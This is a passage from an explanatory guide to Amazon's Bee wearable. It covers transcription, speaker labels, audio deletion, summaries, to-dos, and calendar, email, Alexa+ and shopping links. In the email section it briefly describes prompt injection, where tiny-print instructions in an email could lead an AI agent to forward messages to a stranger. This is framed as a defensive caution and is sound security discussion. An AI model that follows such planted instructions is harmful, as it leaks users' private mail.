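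Filtering out background noise, such as clattering plates, can also remove speech. Americans often barely pronounce the "t" in "can't", so a filter that suppresses faint sounds may remove it too.

The device then must send the sound to the phone. Bee's setup includes pairing the two, which suggests that they connect over Bluetooth. The device probably compresses the sound before sending it. Common compression methods can carry clear speech at about 24 kilobits a second, which reduces an hour of speech from about 115 megabytes to 11 and saves battery power.

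There is good evidence that the audio goes to a server next, though Amazon's announcement does not describe this step. In the conference talk *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence*, Korshakov (2026), one of Bee's founding engineers, explained that the phone connects to Bee's servers, where Bee runs its own AI models, but did not name the speech recognizer. On its Pioneer product page, Bee wrote that it was testing models that could run "directly on device" but was not ready to release them broadly. If Bee has released them since, the friend's voice might not have to leave the phone.

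### When the phone is out of range or offline

It is unclear what Bee does if this chain breaks. Amazon has not said whether Frontier can store sound while away from the phone. Doing so would not take much memory, because eight megabytes would hold about 44 minutes of compressed speech.

A phone without an internet connection is an easier problem, because the app could store the audio on the phone and upload it later. Six hours of conversation on a plane would take up about 65 megabytes, which any recent phone can spare. However, the processing would no longer happen in real time, and the audio of a private conversation could stay on the phone until the phone reconnected.

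When Korshakov said that Bee does not need the owner's phone to be online, he was referring to its agent, the software that carries out tasks for the owner. The agent can work on information that has already reached the servers, but it cannot transcribe a conversation that is still on the wristband.

Owners can test the first case by leaving the phone at home, talking for ten minutes on a walk and checking for a transcript when they return. To test the second, they can put the phone in airplane mode with Bluetooth on, talk, and then reconnect.

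### Speech recognition

A speech recognizer chooses words based on how well they fit the sound and how likely people are to say them. For words *W* and a sound *X*, these factors are P(*X* | *W*) and P(*W*), and by Bayes' rule the most probable words are those with the highest product of the two. Many modern recognizers directly estimate the probability of the words given the sound, but they still favor words that were common in their training data.

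This is a particular problem for names. If the sound fits "Dana" twice as well as "Diana", but "Diana" is five times as common in the training data, the recognizer will print "Diana". A list of the owner's contacts could help correct such errors. Bee says the Pioneer works with Google Contacts, but it describes the link as a way to manage contacts and does not mention using them to improve transcripts.

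Later words can also help identify earlier ones. In the friend's sentence, "but Dana can" suggests a contrast, which makes "can't" more likely than "can" in the first half. A recognizer can use this clue only if it waits for the rest of the sentence before committing to a word. Amazon's phrase "real time" is compatible with a delay of a few seconds.

### Languages

Bee says that the Pioneer supports 40 languages and handles conversations that mix them "seamlessly". Fernandez says that the Frontier and Eclipse support more than 40. These counts don't measure accuracy, and recognizers are usually much better at languages with a lot of training data. A device that supports both English and Icelandic can make several times as many mistakes in Icelandic.

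Conversations that mix languages are harder to transcribe than the word "seamlessly" suggests. Some recognizers first identify the language of a stretch of speech, then transcribe all of it in that language. If a grandmother switches from English to Spanish halfway through a sentence, the recognizer may turn the Spanish half into similar-sounding English words. Bee's setup asks for language preferences, but it is unclear whether choosing English makes this mistake more likely. A bilingual family may want to test a few mixed sentences, preferably with names and dates, before relying on the notes.

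### Who said what

A promise to be free on the thirtieth means little unless the transcript shows who made it. Speaker identification usually works this out in two stages. In the first, software cuts the audio where the voice changes, converts each piece into a few hundred numbers that describe the voice, and groups pieces with similar numbers under a label such as "Speaker 1". In the second, it compares each group with the voices it already has on file.

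Engineers choose how similar two pieces of speech must be to count as the same speaker. A common measure scores a perfect match as 1. If the cutoff is 0.7, two sisters who score 0.75 against each other count as one speaker, while a man with a cold who scores 0.65 against his usual voice counts as two. Moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of mistake makes the other more common.

Bee keeps a record of its owner's voice. The Pioneer page lists voice training as part of setup, and Frontier has a similar step. In a post that Amazon published in early 2026, however, the founders wrote that Bee needed "no setup, no training, no manual input". The product page is more convincing because it describes the actual steps.

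Other people do not go through voice training. TechCrunch's *Hands-on with Bee, Amazon's latest AI wearable*, a January 2026 test of the older device, described tapping in the app to confirm who was speaking. Frontier may require less input from the user, since Siegler found that it identified relatives by name without samples of their voices.

Bee probably gets such names from the conversation itself. If someone says "Thanks, Dana" and another voice answers, that voice is probably Dana's. But the friend in the restaurant mentions Dana because Dana is somewhere else. Software that linked the name to the nearest unknown voice would label the friend "Dana", and the transcript would show Dana declining the thirtieth and offering Dana as a replacement. A person would spot that mistake immediately, but would be much less likely to notice it if the friend had said only "Dana can do the thirtieth".

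Speaker identification also complicates the claim that Bee keeps no audio. To recognize the owner in later conversations, Bee has to keep a numerical description of the owner's voice, known as a voiceprint. It might do the same for relatives, or it might work out who they are from the words each time. A voiceprint can identify a person, even though it can't be played back as a conversation. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect one.

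### Splitting the day into conversations

An owner who leaves capture on all day wants a separate transcript for each conversation. The Pioneer's double press lets the owner mark the end of a conversation, and switching capture off presumably does the same. Bee may also use long silences or changes of topic, but it has not explained its rules. Two consecutive meetings with the same people in the same room are a good test, because neither a change of voices nor a long silence separates them.

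*Hands-on with Bee* found that the app divided conversations into sections with different colors. This makes a long meeting easier to search, but it could also put a statement and its correction in different sections, for example if the friend says over dessert, "Actually, I can do the thirtieth after all."

### Deleting the audio

Amazon says that Bee deletes audio after processing it, but that could happen at two different times. If Bee needs the audio only to recognize words, it could delete each piece within seconds. If it compares all the voices at the end of a conversation, it has to keep the audio until then, so it would keep the start of a three-hour dinner for three hours. The double press shows that Bee does some of its work at the end of a conversation, though that work may involve only text.

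Siegler wrote that Bee can also make recordings, which would contradict Amazon. Siegler does not name a mode that does this, and Amazon says that audio from all Bee devices "cannot be accessed or shared". The likeliest explanation is a loose use of the word. Amazon itself writes that owners get a prompt to ask call participants for permission "each time a recording is started", in the same sentence that says audio is never stored. (This also indicates how often the reminder should appear, at least for calls.)

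There is no good evidence yet that any mode keeps audio. The most plausible candidate is Voice Notes, the feature for dictating a thought to Bee. Amazon says a spoken thought will be "there waiting for you", which could mean text or sound. An owner could check by leaving a voice note and looking for a play button.

Once the audio is deleted, the owner can't check a word by listening or transcribe the conversation again. An error may go unnoticed for weeks, because a transcript that reads "I can do the thirteenth" looks correct, and by then the friend may have forgotten too.

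The best protection against transcription errors is to repeat important details aloud. If the owner answers, "So not the thirtieth, three-zero", the recognizer processes the date twice. If it had a one-in-ten chance of getting the date wrong each time, and the errors were independent, it would get both wrong once in a hundred times. When the two versions differ, the owner knows to ask. The errors are not fully independent, because the same noise may cover both sentences, but saying the date differently the second time helps.

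Deletion probably makes Bee harder to improve as well. Engineers measure a speech recognizer's accuracy by comparing its output with a correct transcript, which a person usually makes by listening to the audio. If Bee deletes customers' audio and nobody at Amazon can read their transcripts, its engineers have to rely on other recordings, such as those of paid volunteers, and few of those may have been made in noisy restaurants.

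### Ten million tokens a year

Korshakov said one person usually captures about ten million tokens a year. A token is the unit of text a language model works with, often a word or part of one. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so ten million tokens are about 7.5 million words a year, or roughly 20,500 a day. At 150 words a minute, this is about two hours and 17 minutes of speech a day.

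The estimate is rough because many other languages need more tokens per word, and Korshakov did not say whether the total includes anything besides speech, such as speaker labels. The total presumably covers everyone the device picks up, so much of the text may come from people who do not own a Bee.

Bee does not have to delete audio to save space. At 150 words a minute, 7.5 million words take 833 hours to say. Compressed, that much audio would take up about nine gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Privacy is therefore a better explanation for Bee's decision to delete it.

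Even if Bee got 95% of words right, about a thousand of the 20,500 words in an average day's transcripts would be wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, like "a" for "the", but the owner could not realistically read the full transcripts every evening to find the others.

### What the tests found

Almost all published tests of Bee's transcripts used the older device, the Pioneer. Before Amazon bought Bee in July 2025, Victoria Song of The Verge wore one for a month and found that it tended to confuse real conversations with television, TikTok videos, music and films. She called some of the results "fanfiction", a word Al-Sibai quoted in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*.

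Bee can mistake television dialogue for conversation in the room even when the recognizer gets every word right. An accurate transcript of a crime drama could include a murder confession, and Bee has to work out separately that nobody in the room said it. Bee could ignore any conversation in which the owner never speaks, but that would also exclude lectures, which Amazon gives as a use for the device. It would also fail if the owner talked back to the television.

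TechCrunch tested the older device twice in 2026. Its January hands-on described the colored sections and tapping to confirm speakers. In May, *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable and am both intrigued and slightly creeped out* (2026) praised the summaries but called the transcripts "a bit of a mess". AI Directory's summary of the May test added that speaker names often needed fixing by hand.

Researchers have found that a messy transcript can still lead to a good summary. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions for systems that transcribe conversations from distant microphones. It uses a version of the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words people actually said. This version also penalizes words assigned to the wrong speaker. On recordings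 of office meetings, where people often talk over each other, the best systems had an error rate of about 11%. Some systems with rates above 50% led to summaries of roughly the same quality, because language models are good at working around errors.

At an error rate of 11%, the friend's eight-word sentence would be transcribed correctly about 39% of the time if errors fell at random. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more than 39% of such sentences would be correct. The systems competed in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are probably better. But several of the recordings used more microphones than Frontier's two, and a restaurant is usually louder than an office.

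A good summary is therefore weak evidence of an accurate transcript. In the only trial of Frontier to appear by late October 2026, Siegler judged the summaries ("maybe not 100% accurate") but did not measure the transcripts, so the trial is limited evidence of their accuracy.

Bee seems to have become a little more cautious in its claims. A later help page drops "perfect" from the company's earlier promise of "perfect understanding", but still gives no error rate. Because Bee deletes the audio, a reviewer who wanted to measure Frontier's error rate would have to run an ordinary recorder beside it, with everyone's permission, and compare the transcript with the recording word by word.

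## Summaries, stored memories and suggested to-dos

Few owners will read their full transcripts, so most will mainly see the shorter texts that language models write from them. A summary covers one conversation, and a recap covers one day. A stored memory is a lasting fact about the owner or someone they know, such as "married to Sarah". A suggested to-do is a task that Bee infers from a conversation and offers to the owner.

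### The four outputs

Bee and Amazon use different names for these features. Bee calls recaps "daily summaries" and stored memories "facts", while Amazon writes that owners can "review memories from the past few days", which probably means recaps. Bee's API, which lets programmers use the data in their own software, lists summaries and facts separately. An owner who deletes a summary may therefore still have to delete a stored memory that came from the same conversation.

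| Output | What it covers | What Bee writes it from | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | One conversation | The transcript | Edit, bookmark or delete it |
| Recap | One day | The day's conversations, plus email and calendar if connected | Read or search it |
| Stored memory | One lasting fact | Any conversation | Confirm, edit or delete it |
| Suggested to-do | One task | A conversation | Accept or dismiss it |

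Bee also publishes a command-line tool, a program run by typing commands, that saves owners' data as text files. Each conversation's file contains a short summary, a longer one, the location, any web links Bee suggests, and the transcript. Each day's file contains the recap of what happened, the number of conversations, and the places the owner visited. There is also a daily brief, which Bee describes as a list of calendar events and emails, to help the owner prepare for the day.

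A stored memory can go out of date because it describes the present, whereas an accurate summary of a past event stays accurate. One of Bee's own examples of a fact, "deadline is March 15", becomes misleading if the client moves the deadline.

### A worked example

On Monday, November 2, 2026, an owner tells a colleague named Priya, "I'll send you the budget by Thursday, and let's meet Friday at ten." Priya agrees. The table illustrates what Bee might produce from this conversation and is not output from a real device.

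| Output | Plausible text |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Owner: "I'll send you the budget by Thursday, and let's meet Friday at ten." |
| Summary | You agreed to send Priya the budget by Thursday and to meet on Friday at 10 a.m. |
| Recap | You had five conversations, mostly about the budget. You and Priya will meet on Friday. |
| Stored memory | Works with Priya on the budget |
| Suggested to-do | Send Priya the budget by Thursday, November 5 |

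Even this simple sentence requires several inferences. The language model needs the speaker labels to identify "I" and "you". If Bee swaps the labels, it attributes the owner's promise to Priya, and on Thursday each may be waiting for the other to provide the budget. The model also has to infer that "ten" means the morning, which is a safe assumption for two colleagues but less safe for two friends making evening plans.

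"Let's meet" is only a proposal until Priya accepts it. If she had answered, "I'm away Friday", the meeting wouldn't happen, but the first half of the sentence would still be a promise. A meeting also belongs in a calendar more than on a to-do list, and Bee can draft an invitation.

The stored memory is the most speculative of the five texts. Its claim that Priya is a colleague rests on one sentence about a budget, which would also fit a client or the treasurer of a parents' association.

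Dates can also go wrong when other software reads exported conversations. Bee's command-line tool exports times in UTC, the international reference time, which is eight hours ahead of Seattle in November. If someone in Seattle says "I'll do it tomorrow" at 6 p.m. on a Wednesday that month, the exported time is 2 a.m. on Thursday. Other software that doesn't convert the time would set the task for Friday, a day late.

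### Promises that are hard to recognize

Small changes to the owner's sentence make it much harder to tell whether there is a task at all.

Suppose the owner has already missed the deadline twice and says, "Oh, I'll definitely send you the budget by Thursday", and both of them laugh. Priya knows from the tone that the owner doesn't mean it. The transcript probably doesn't capture the tone, so a model working only from the text gets what looks like a firm promise, especially with the word "definitely". An obvious exaggeration, such as a promise to deliver the budget by carrier pigeon, is easier to recognize because the words themselves show that it's a joke.

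Someone other than the owner may also make a promise. If Priya says, "I'll send you the budget by Thursday", the owner has nothing to send, although "Check that Priya sent the budget" might be a useful to-do. If Priya says that Tom promised to send it, the model has to keep track of three people, including Tom, who isn't in the room. Bee describes to-dos as "action items extracted from your conversations", which doesn't specify whose action items they are.

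Conditional commitments are hard to turn into to-dos. "I'll send you the budget by Thursday if I have time" can be a real plan or a polite refusal, depending on who says it. Even if the model interprets the condition correctly, a to-do has no separate field for it. Bee's documentation lists only an identifying number, the text, whether the to-do is complete, and an optional alarm, so the condition is kept only if the model writes it into the text. The alarm can go off at a certain time, but the documented format has no alarm triggered by an event, such as a client signing a contract.

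In the last case, a character in a television drama says, "I'll have the money to you by Thursday," and Bee could mistake the line for real conversation. Al-Sibai reported that Bee made this kind of mistake when Victoria Song tried the Pioneer.

Bee could exclude the television and Priya's promise by suggesting a to-do only when the owner's voice makes the promise. It can recognize the owner's voice from setup, though the company has not said that it applies such a rule. A rule strict enough to exclude the television would also miss one of the most common ways of making a promise at work, which is to accept a task without describing it. If Priya asks, "Can you send me the budget by Thursday?" and the owner says, "Sure", only Priya's words describe the task.

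### Accepting or dismissing a suggestion

Bee's command-line tool keeps suggestions separate from ordinary to-dos, and a suggestion becomes a to-do only when the owner accepts it, so a wrong one does limited harm. If Bee mistakes a line from a television drama for a task, the owner can dismiss the suggestion in a few seconds. Suggested to-dos require Bee Pro, according to EconoTimes.

It makes sense for Bee to suggest even uncertain tasks, because dismissing a suggestion is quick. Suppose dismissing a false suggestion takes five seconds, while forgetting a promise leads to ten minutes of apologizing and catching up. A suggestion then saves time on average if the promise has more than a 5/(600 + 5) chance of being real, or about 0.8%.

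At that threshold, though, the owner would have to dismiss about 120 false suggestions for every real one, and would stop reading the list long before dismissing that many. A false suggestion does harm mainly by making the owner a little less likely to read the next one. Bee does not disclose the confidence level its software requires before making a suggestion.

Bee will also miss some promises when it suggests to-dos. It publishes sample requests that owners can give to an AI agent connected to their data, including one to find anything the owner "said I would do but did not convert into a todo". This is a useful weekly check, particularly for owners who dismiss suggestions quickly. But the agent works from the same stored data, so it is unlikely to recover a promise that the speech recognizer got wrong.

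### How far to trust a stored memory

Bee divides stored memories into confirmed and unconfirmed facts. In a guide for AI agents, Bee defines a confirmed fact as one that the owner has verified or that was "clearly stated in conversations". It tells agents to trust confirmed facts and to treat the rest as possibly inaccurate.

The first half of the definition is sound, but the second half is too broad, because people can clearly state things that are false. An owner might claim a peanut allergy to avoid eating a neighbor's cake, and the actor in the television drama also clearly states things that are untrue. The command-line tool has a command for confirming a fact, but Bee does not explain whether a "clearly stated" fact skips that step.

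The accuracy of a stored fact such as "allergic to peanuts", one of Bee's own examples, depends heavily on the speaker labels. If a dinner guest mentions the allergy and Bee attributes the words to the owner, it may store a false fact about the owner and nothing about the guest. The false fact is a nuisance, but the owner could endanger the guest by later relying on Bee to plan a meal for them, so it is safer to ask the guest directly.

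Bee says owners can correct such mistakes by editing or deleting facts on the app's memory screen. One of its sample requests also asks an agent to watch for contradictions between facts. This would catch a memory that the owner is vegetarian if another memory gives steak as the owner's favorite food, but it would miss a false memory that nothing contradicts.

Many stored memories are also about other people. For example, "Manager is John" is a fact about both the owner and John, but only the owner has a memory screen where it can be corrected.

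### Templates, Daily Insights, Voice Notes and the chat assistant

Bee uses templates to turn the transcript of a conversation into a summary that suits the setting. In Amazon's examples, a student gets a study plan from a lecture and a salesperson gets a list of next steps from a client meeting. The October announcement adds care plans and brainstorms.

A fixed format makes it easier to find things, but it can also lead to errors. If a template has a heading for next steps and the meeting ended without any, a language model may list a passing remark as one. The risk is greatest for care plans, because "fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" sound similar and either looks reliable in a neatly formatted plan. A patient should check the dose against the prescription.

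Daily Insights analyzes conversations over weeks or months, along with emails, calendar data and health readings if the owner connects them. It reports patterns, such as trends in the owner's mood or shifts in a relationship, and recommends goals based on them. Bee's founders say it can also reveal commitments that the owner makes on Mondays and drops by Fridays.

That example is harder than it sounds, because Bee only has information that the owner captures or connects. If the owner promises Priya the budget aloud on Monday and hands her a printed copy on Thursday without saying anything, the promise seems forgotten even though the owner kept it. Mood is affected in the same way, since someone who uses Bee mainly in tense budget meetings will sound tense even if they are relaxed on weekends.

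Software that looks for many patterns will find some by chance. If Bee checked for a link between the owner's mood and each of 20 people, and each check independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Amazon does not explain how Daily Insights distinguishes real patterns from coincidences, so a reported pattern alone is a poor reason to end a friendship.

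Voice Notes, the simplest of these features and probably the most dependable, turns a dictated thought into text. According to Bee's documentation, the result can include the raw words, a cleaned-up version, a short reply, a follow-up and a list of to-dos. Because all of these are text, Voice Notes is less likely to be an exception to Amazon's promise not to keep audio, although the documentation may not cover everything Bee stores.

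A voice note avoids most of the difficult cases above because it has one speaker, close to the microphone, who wants Bee to take note. An owner who has just left Priya's office can say, "Send Priya the budget by Thursday, whatever I said about having time." Bee's user guide similarly recommends saying the main points aloud after a conversation. This gives the model a clear statement to work from, though talking alone in public can look a little odd.

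The chat assistant answers questions from the stored data. Bee's *Your AI, your memory* gives examples such as "What was I just talking about?" and "Who is John and how do I know him?" Owners can choose the tone and format of the answers and rename the assistant (Bee suggests "Buzz").

The second question is a good test for anyone who knows two Johns. If Bee has merged them, the assistant may describe one man who is both the owner's manager and plumber. A question about forgotten commitments is also risky, because the assistant may answer that there are none when Bee has missed them, and the owner is asking because they can't remember.

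The assistant has to find the right conversations to answer such questions. Bee's command-line tool offers two kinds of search, and the chat may use similar methods. A keyword search for "budget" finds conversations that contain the word. A neural search converts the question and each conversation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest matches. It could find a meeting where everyone always called the budget "the numbers", but neural search is slower and can return loosely related conversations.

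### What users have found

Siegler published the only trial of Frontier on October 25, 2026, ten days after the device went on sale. Siegler, who had bought the device, found that setup took little work and included a short step to teach Bee the owner's voice. Bee identified relatives by name and picked up what Siegler called their "wants and needs", which Siegler found both creepy and "sort of awesome".

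The trial's main example was the dispute over the hotel drink. Siegler praised the summaries, bullet points and suggested tasks, and was "honestly shocked" by their quality, but was more careful about their accuracy: "Maybe not 100% accurate, but close enough for the purposes of aiding recall."

Reviews of the older Pioneer have also been mostly positive. TechCrunch was positive about the summaries in its May 2026 trial, and Quinn, in *Skeptic's hands-on review*, called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good". Song's trial was the least favorable, but it was a year earlier, and Bee has probably changed its software since.

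Four users are too few to show how often Bee is right or wrong, but their trials give examples of both. In Siegler's trial, Bee identified a family without being given names, and in Song's it mistook television for real life.

If a reviewer checked 30 suggested to-dos over a week and found them all correct, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, since a device that gets one in ten wrong has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right. Siegler does not report how many to-dos or summaries the trial covered.

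Reviewers are also more likely to notice false suggestions than missed promises. Suppose an owner makes ten promises in a week and Bee suggests twelve to-dos, eight of which match those promises. The four false suggestions appear on the screen, but the owner will notice the two missed promises only by remembering them. A fairer test would be to write down every promise on paper for a week, without opening the app, and then compare that list with Bee's.

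Summaries are similarly hard to review, because a reviewer who reads one on the evening of the conversation still remembers what happened and can fill in the gaps without noticing. Bee is most useful months later, when the owner has forgotten the conversation, and a vague summary that seemed fine at first may then be no help. Siegler had Frontier for ten days at most, which is too short to test how well summaries hold up or whether stored memories go out of date.

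### Why a summary is weaker evidence than a recording

A summary is good for jogging the owner's memory but much less useful for convincing someone else, because it leaves out most of the conversation and the model determines what is kept. In its guide for agents, Bee warns that summaries may contain "minor inaccuracies or hallucinations" (hallucinations are made-up statements). It tells agents to use the transcript, whose words it calls "the source of truth", when accuracy matters.

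That is good advice for choosing between the summary and the transcript, but the transcript is also generated by software and may be wrong. The review by Cornell and colleagues suggests that a good summary can hide a bad transcript. Without the audio, the owner and the other person can't check the text if they disagree about it.

The owner can also edit a summary by long-pressing it, according to Bee's user guide. This is useful for correcting a name but makes the summary less convincing to a stranger. Siegler thought that someone probably could manipulate such a summary, and did not expect it to hold up in court.

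The hotel dispute is also difficult because Siegler wanted to show that something had not happened. A summary that recorded Siegler turning down the drink would be fairly good support, but one that didn't mention the drink would be weak support, since summaries leave out small things like drink orders. A full recording would be better, though it would still miss a nod or a finger pointed at a bottle. The hotel would do better to check what the bartender entered at the till, and when.

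## Links to calendars, email, Alexa+ and shopping, and the Bee Pro subscription

If the owner links a calendar account, Bee can create invitations for meetings it has noted. Owners can also link email, photos, health data, Alexa+ and Amazon's store. Bee lists all of these as Bee Pro features.

### What each link does

The owner has to connect each service before Bee can use it. In the table, "not stated" means that Amazon and Bee don't mention the point when they describe the link.

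| Link | What Bee takes in | What comes out | Does the owner approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Messages | Suggested follow-ups, draft emails | Not stated |
| Google Calendar | Events | Invitations | Not stated |
| Microsoft Outlook | Probably messages and events | Draft emails, invitations | Not stated |
| Alexa+ | Not stated | Spoken summaries, insights and to-dos | The owner asks each time |
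| Amazon.com | Not stated | Product recommendations | The owner decides whether to buy |
| Photos | Photos, probably with times and places | Pictures alongside daily memories | Nothing to approve |
| Apple HealthKit | Health readings | Patterns and context | Nothing to approve |
| Desktop app | Not stated | Summaries, product recommendations | Nothing to approve |
| Developer interface | Facts and to-dos from other programs | Most of what Bee stores | Once, at login |

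Amazon says Bee connects to "many apps", but the only outside productivity services it names are Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook. EconoTimes lists the same three. Someone who keeps tasks in Todoist or talks to colleagues on Slack would have to copy things over by hand. Bee says "more integrations are on the way" but doesn't name them, and it does not appear to have announced any since the launch.

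### Email and calendars

The email link looks for important messages and suggests follow-ups, according to Bee. This could catch changes made after a conversation was recorded. For example, if Priya emails on Tuesday to move the meeting to eleven, Monday's transcript will have the wrong time. Amazon doesn't explain whether Bee would then correct an invitation it had already drafted.

Bee describes the benefit of the calendar link vaguely, as "continuity and context". The clearest use is the daily brief. TechRadar's *Amazon's Bee AI assistant is now a wearable listening device* (2026) reports that the new devices can also set event reminders.

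Amazon doesn't specify whether Bee uses Outlook's email, its calendar or both. It probably uses both, since Amazon describes drafting emails and creating invitations without limiting either to Google's services.

Many of Amazon's examples involve work meetings, but some owners may be unable to link a work account because employers can block outside apps from the Google and Microsoft accounts they manage. These owners could link a personal calendar instead, but it would contain few of their work meetings.

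### From "Friday at ten" to an invitation

Actions is Bee's feature for drafting emails and calendar invitations from what people said. Amazon hasn't published its steps, but any software that turned the owner's conversation with Priya into an invitation would have to do roughly the following:

1. Transcribe the owner's proposal and Priya's answer.
2. Recognize that the two of them agreed to meet.
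3. Convert "Friday at ten" into 10 a.m. on Friday, November 6, 2026.
4. Find Priya's email address.
5. Fill in whatever nobody mentioned, such as a title, a length and a place.
6. Show the owner the draft.
7. Add the event to the calendar and send Priya the invitation.

The third step is harder than it looks. US clocks went back an hour on Sunday, November 1, the day before the conversation, so 10 a.m. in Seattle on that Friday is 18:00 UTC instead of 17:00, as it was a week earlier. Software that used the old UTC offset would schedule the meeting for 9 a.m. If the two had talked by phone and Priya worked in New York, "ten" could also mean 10 a.m. there, which is 7 a.m. in Seattle.

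Finding the right address is difficult because people rarely use surnames with colleagues. An owner's contacts might include Priya from the finance department and Priya the dentist. Recent emails about the budget would indicate which Priya is meant, so the invitation is more likely to reach the right person if the owner has linked email as well as a calendar.

Calendar apps usually set a meeting to 30 or 60 minutes unless someone changes it. A wrong length does little harm to Priya, but it could make the owner look free at 10:30.

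The two people may also agree on who will send the invitation. If Priya says, "Sure, I'll set it up", a second invitation from the owner would put the meeting in both calendars twice. The same could happen if Priya also wears a Bee and both devices draft an invitation from the same sentence.

### Suggesting, drafting and sending

A suggestion, such as "Schedule a meeting with Priya", stays in the Bee app. A draft contains the finished text of an email or invitation, but only the owner can see it. After Bee or the owner sends the invitation, the owner can still cancel the meeting, but Priya may already have read any careless wording.

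Amazon's descriptions of Actions leave it unclear whether Bee sends emails and invitations or only prepares them. In early 2026, Amazon wrote that Bee can draft the email, create the invitation "and handle it for you", which sounds as if Bee also sends them. Its October announcement omits that phrase and mentions only drafting emails and creating invitations. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* reported that Zollo, Bee's chief executive, wanted the wearable to be more proactive. None of these descriptions establishes whether Bee asks for approval before sending anything.

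When a program uses Microsoft's standard interface to add an event with guests to an Outlook calendar, Microsoft emails the guests immediately. If Bee uses this interface, guests could receive invitations as soon as it creates an event, unless it gets the owner's approval first. Google lets the program choose whether to notify guests.

When an owner connects an Outlook account, the permission screen can show whether Bee is able to send email. Microsoft has separate permissions for writing drafts and sending mail, and Bee can't send without the second. Google's usual permission for creating Gmail drafts also covers sending, so a Gmail user who grants it can't tell from the screen whether Bee will only write drafts.

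A cautious owner could test whether Bee sends emails on its own by telling a friend, "I'll email you that recipe", and then checking the sent folder. It would be sensible to warn the friend first, and to repeat the test by proposing a meeting and checking the calendar.

Reviewing Bee's drafts takes little time and can prevent mistakes. If Bee drafts ten messages a week and one in twenty has a wrong name, time or promise, an owner who doesn't review them would send 26 wrong messages a year. Checking each draft for 15 seconds would take a little over two hours a year.

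Review also protects against instructions that other people put in emails for AI software to follow. For example, a line in tiny print might say to forward recent messages to a stranger, and software that can both read the inbox and send mail may follow it. There is no evidence that Bee has this weakness, but the risk is common to AI agents that read email. According to EconoTimes, Trail of Bits, a security firm that Amazon hired to assess Bee's servers, recommended auditing the integrations and the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent runs) once regular users have them.

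### Alexa+

Besides reading out summaries and to-dos, Alexa+ can look up details in the owner's notes. Amazon gives the example of asking for the name of a book that a friend suggested. Alexa+ uses the same notes as the app, so if Bee transcribed the title incorrectly, Alexa+ will read out the wrong one.

Amazon describes Bee sending information to Alexa+ but not receiving any from it. It doesn't mention adding or completing a Bee to-do by voice, so owners may still need the app for that.

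Linking Bee to Alexa could let other people at home hear the owner's notes. The phone app mostly avoids this problem because a phone has a lock, but anyone in a kitchen can talk to the Echo speaker there. If the owner has planned a surprise party, for example, the guest of honor might ask the speaker, "What are my Bee to-dos?" Alexa can learn to recognize individual voices, but Amazon doesn't explain whether it checks the voice before reading out Bee's notes. Even if it does, the guest of honor might overhear the answer from the next room when the owner asks. An owner can test whether Alexa answers other people by having someone else ask about something harmless.

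### Amazon.com

Bee says the Amazon.com link "uses insights from your life to suggest shopping items you might need". The recommendations appear on the Amazon homepage and in Bee's mobile and desktop apps. Neither company describes Bee buying anything by itself, so the owner still has to place the order.

The shopping link can help owners finish errands. An owner who promised to buy dish soap, for example, sees dish soap the next time they open Amazon, which most people would find convenient.

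TechRadar's opinion piece *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity* (2026) accepts that Bee could save people considerable time by recalling appointments and preparing emails. It objects to the shopping link, arguing that product recommendations drawn from private conversations make convenience "feel like surveillance". Amazon does not appear to have replied.

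The best defense of the shopping link is that it is optional and requires a paid Bee Pro subscription. If Amazon had built Bee mainly to sell more products, it would probably offer the link for free to as many people as possible.

But the owner makes that choice for everyone in the conversation. A friend who mentions needing a pregnancy test has not agreed to let that remark influence anyone's shopping page. If the owner's family shares an Amazon account, relatives could see the recommendation and start a rumor about the wrong person.

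A to-do that reads "Buy dish soap" leaves the user free to buy it anywhere, whereas a recommendation on Amazon's homepage encourages them to buy it from Amazon. When Bee showed the Pioneer in 2025, Android Authority reported that Bee's founders planned to make money from hardware and a subscription. The shopping link gives Amazon, Bee's new owner, another way to profit from the notes.

How far the objection applies depends on how much Bee infers. Amazon writes about "items you mention", which would cover the dish soap and little else, but Bee's phrase "insights from your life" is broader. If an owner complains of sleeping badly, software that works from insights might recommend a mattress even if they never mentioned one. Many people would welcome a reminder about soap but dislike a shop drawing conclusions about their sleep.

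Recommendations can misfire even when the owner wants them. An owner who says, "I'm never buying another air fryer", could be shown air fryers because the remark mentions one. Television commercials could be worse because they are full of product names and reasons to buy, and an early trial of the Pioneer found that Bee confused television with real conversation. An owner who says, "I'm getting Sam a telescope for his birthday", might not want telescope recommendations on the family tablet that week.

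### Photos, health data and the desktop app

Amazon says linking photos to Bee adds "a visual layer" to the owner's daily memories, while Bee says the link adds context to the photos. Both could work by matching times and places, since phones usually save the time and often the location of each photo. For example, Bee could place a picture taken in a café at 1:10 p.m. beside a conversation captured there from 12:50 to 1:40. It is unclear whether Bee also analyzes what the picture shows. iPhones let people share only selected photos with an app, which is a good way to try the link.

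The health link depends on Apple HealthKit, which exists only on Apple devices. Bee says its Android app has "the same core features" as the iPhone version, but Amazon names no Android equivalent to HealthKit, so the link may not be available on Android.

Combining health readings with conversations could reveal useful patterns, such as poor sleep before every budget meeting. It could also suggest a false cause. If the owner's heart rate rises whenever they talk to a particular person, the cause may be the coffee they always drink together.

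The desktop app lets owners read their summaries on a larger screen. Some note-taking programs capture video calls directly from the computer, but Amazon doesn't say in its announcement that Bee's desktop app does this. If an owner takes a call through headphones, the app may not capture the other side.

### The developer interface

Programmers can use Bee's data in their own software after unlocking Developer Mode by tapping the version number in the Bee app five times. Bee lists the iPhone app as a requirement, so Android owners may not be able to do this yet.

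Other programs can then read the owner's profile, conversations, facts, to-dos and daily summaries. They can also create, change and delete facts and to-dos. A live stream can notify a program each time Bee transcribes a new remark or creates a to-do. An owner who can program could use this to get around the short list of productivity apps, for example by having each new to-do copied into Todoist.

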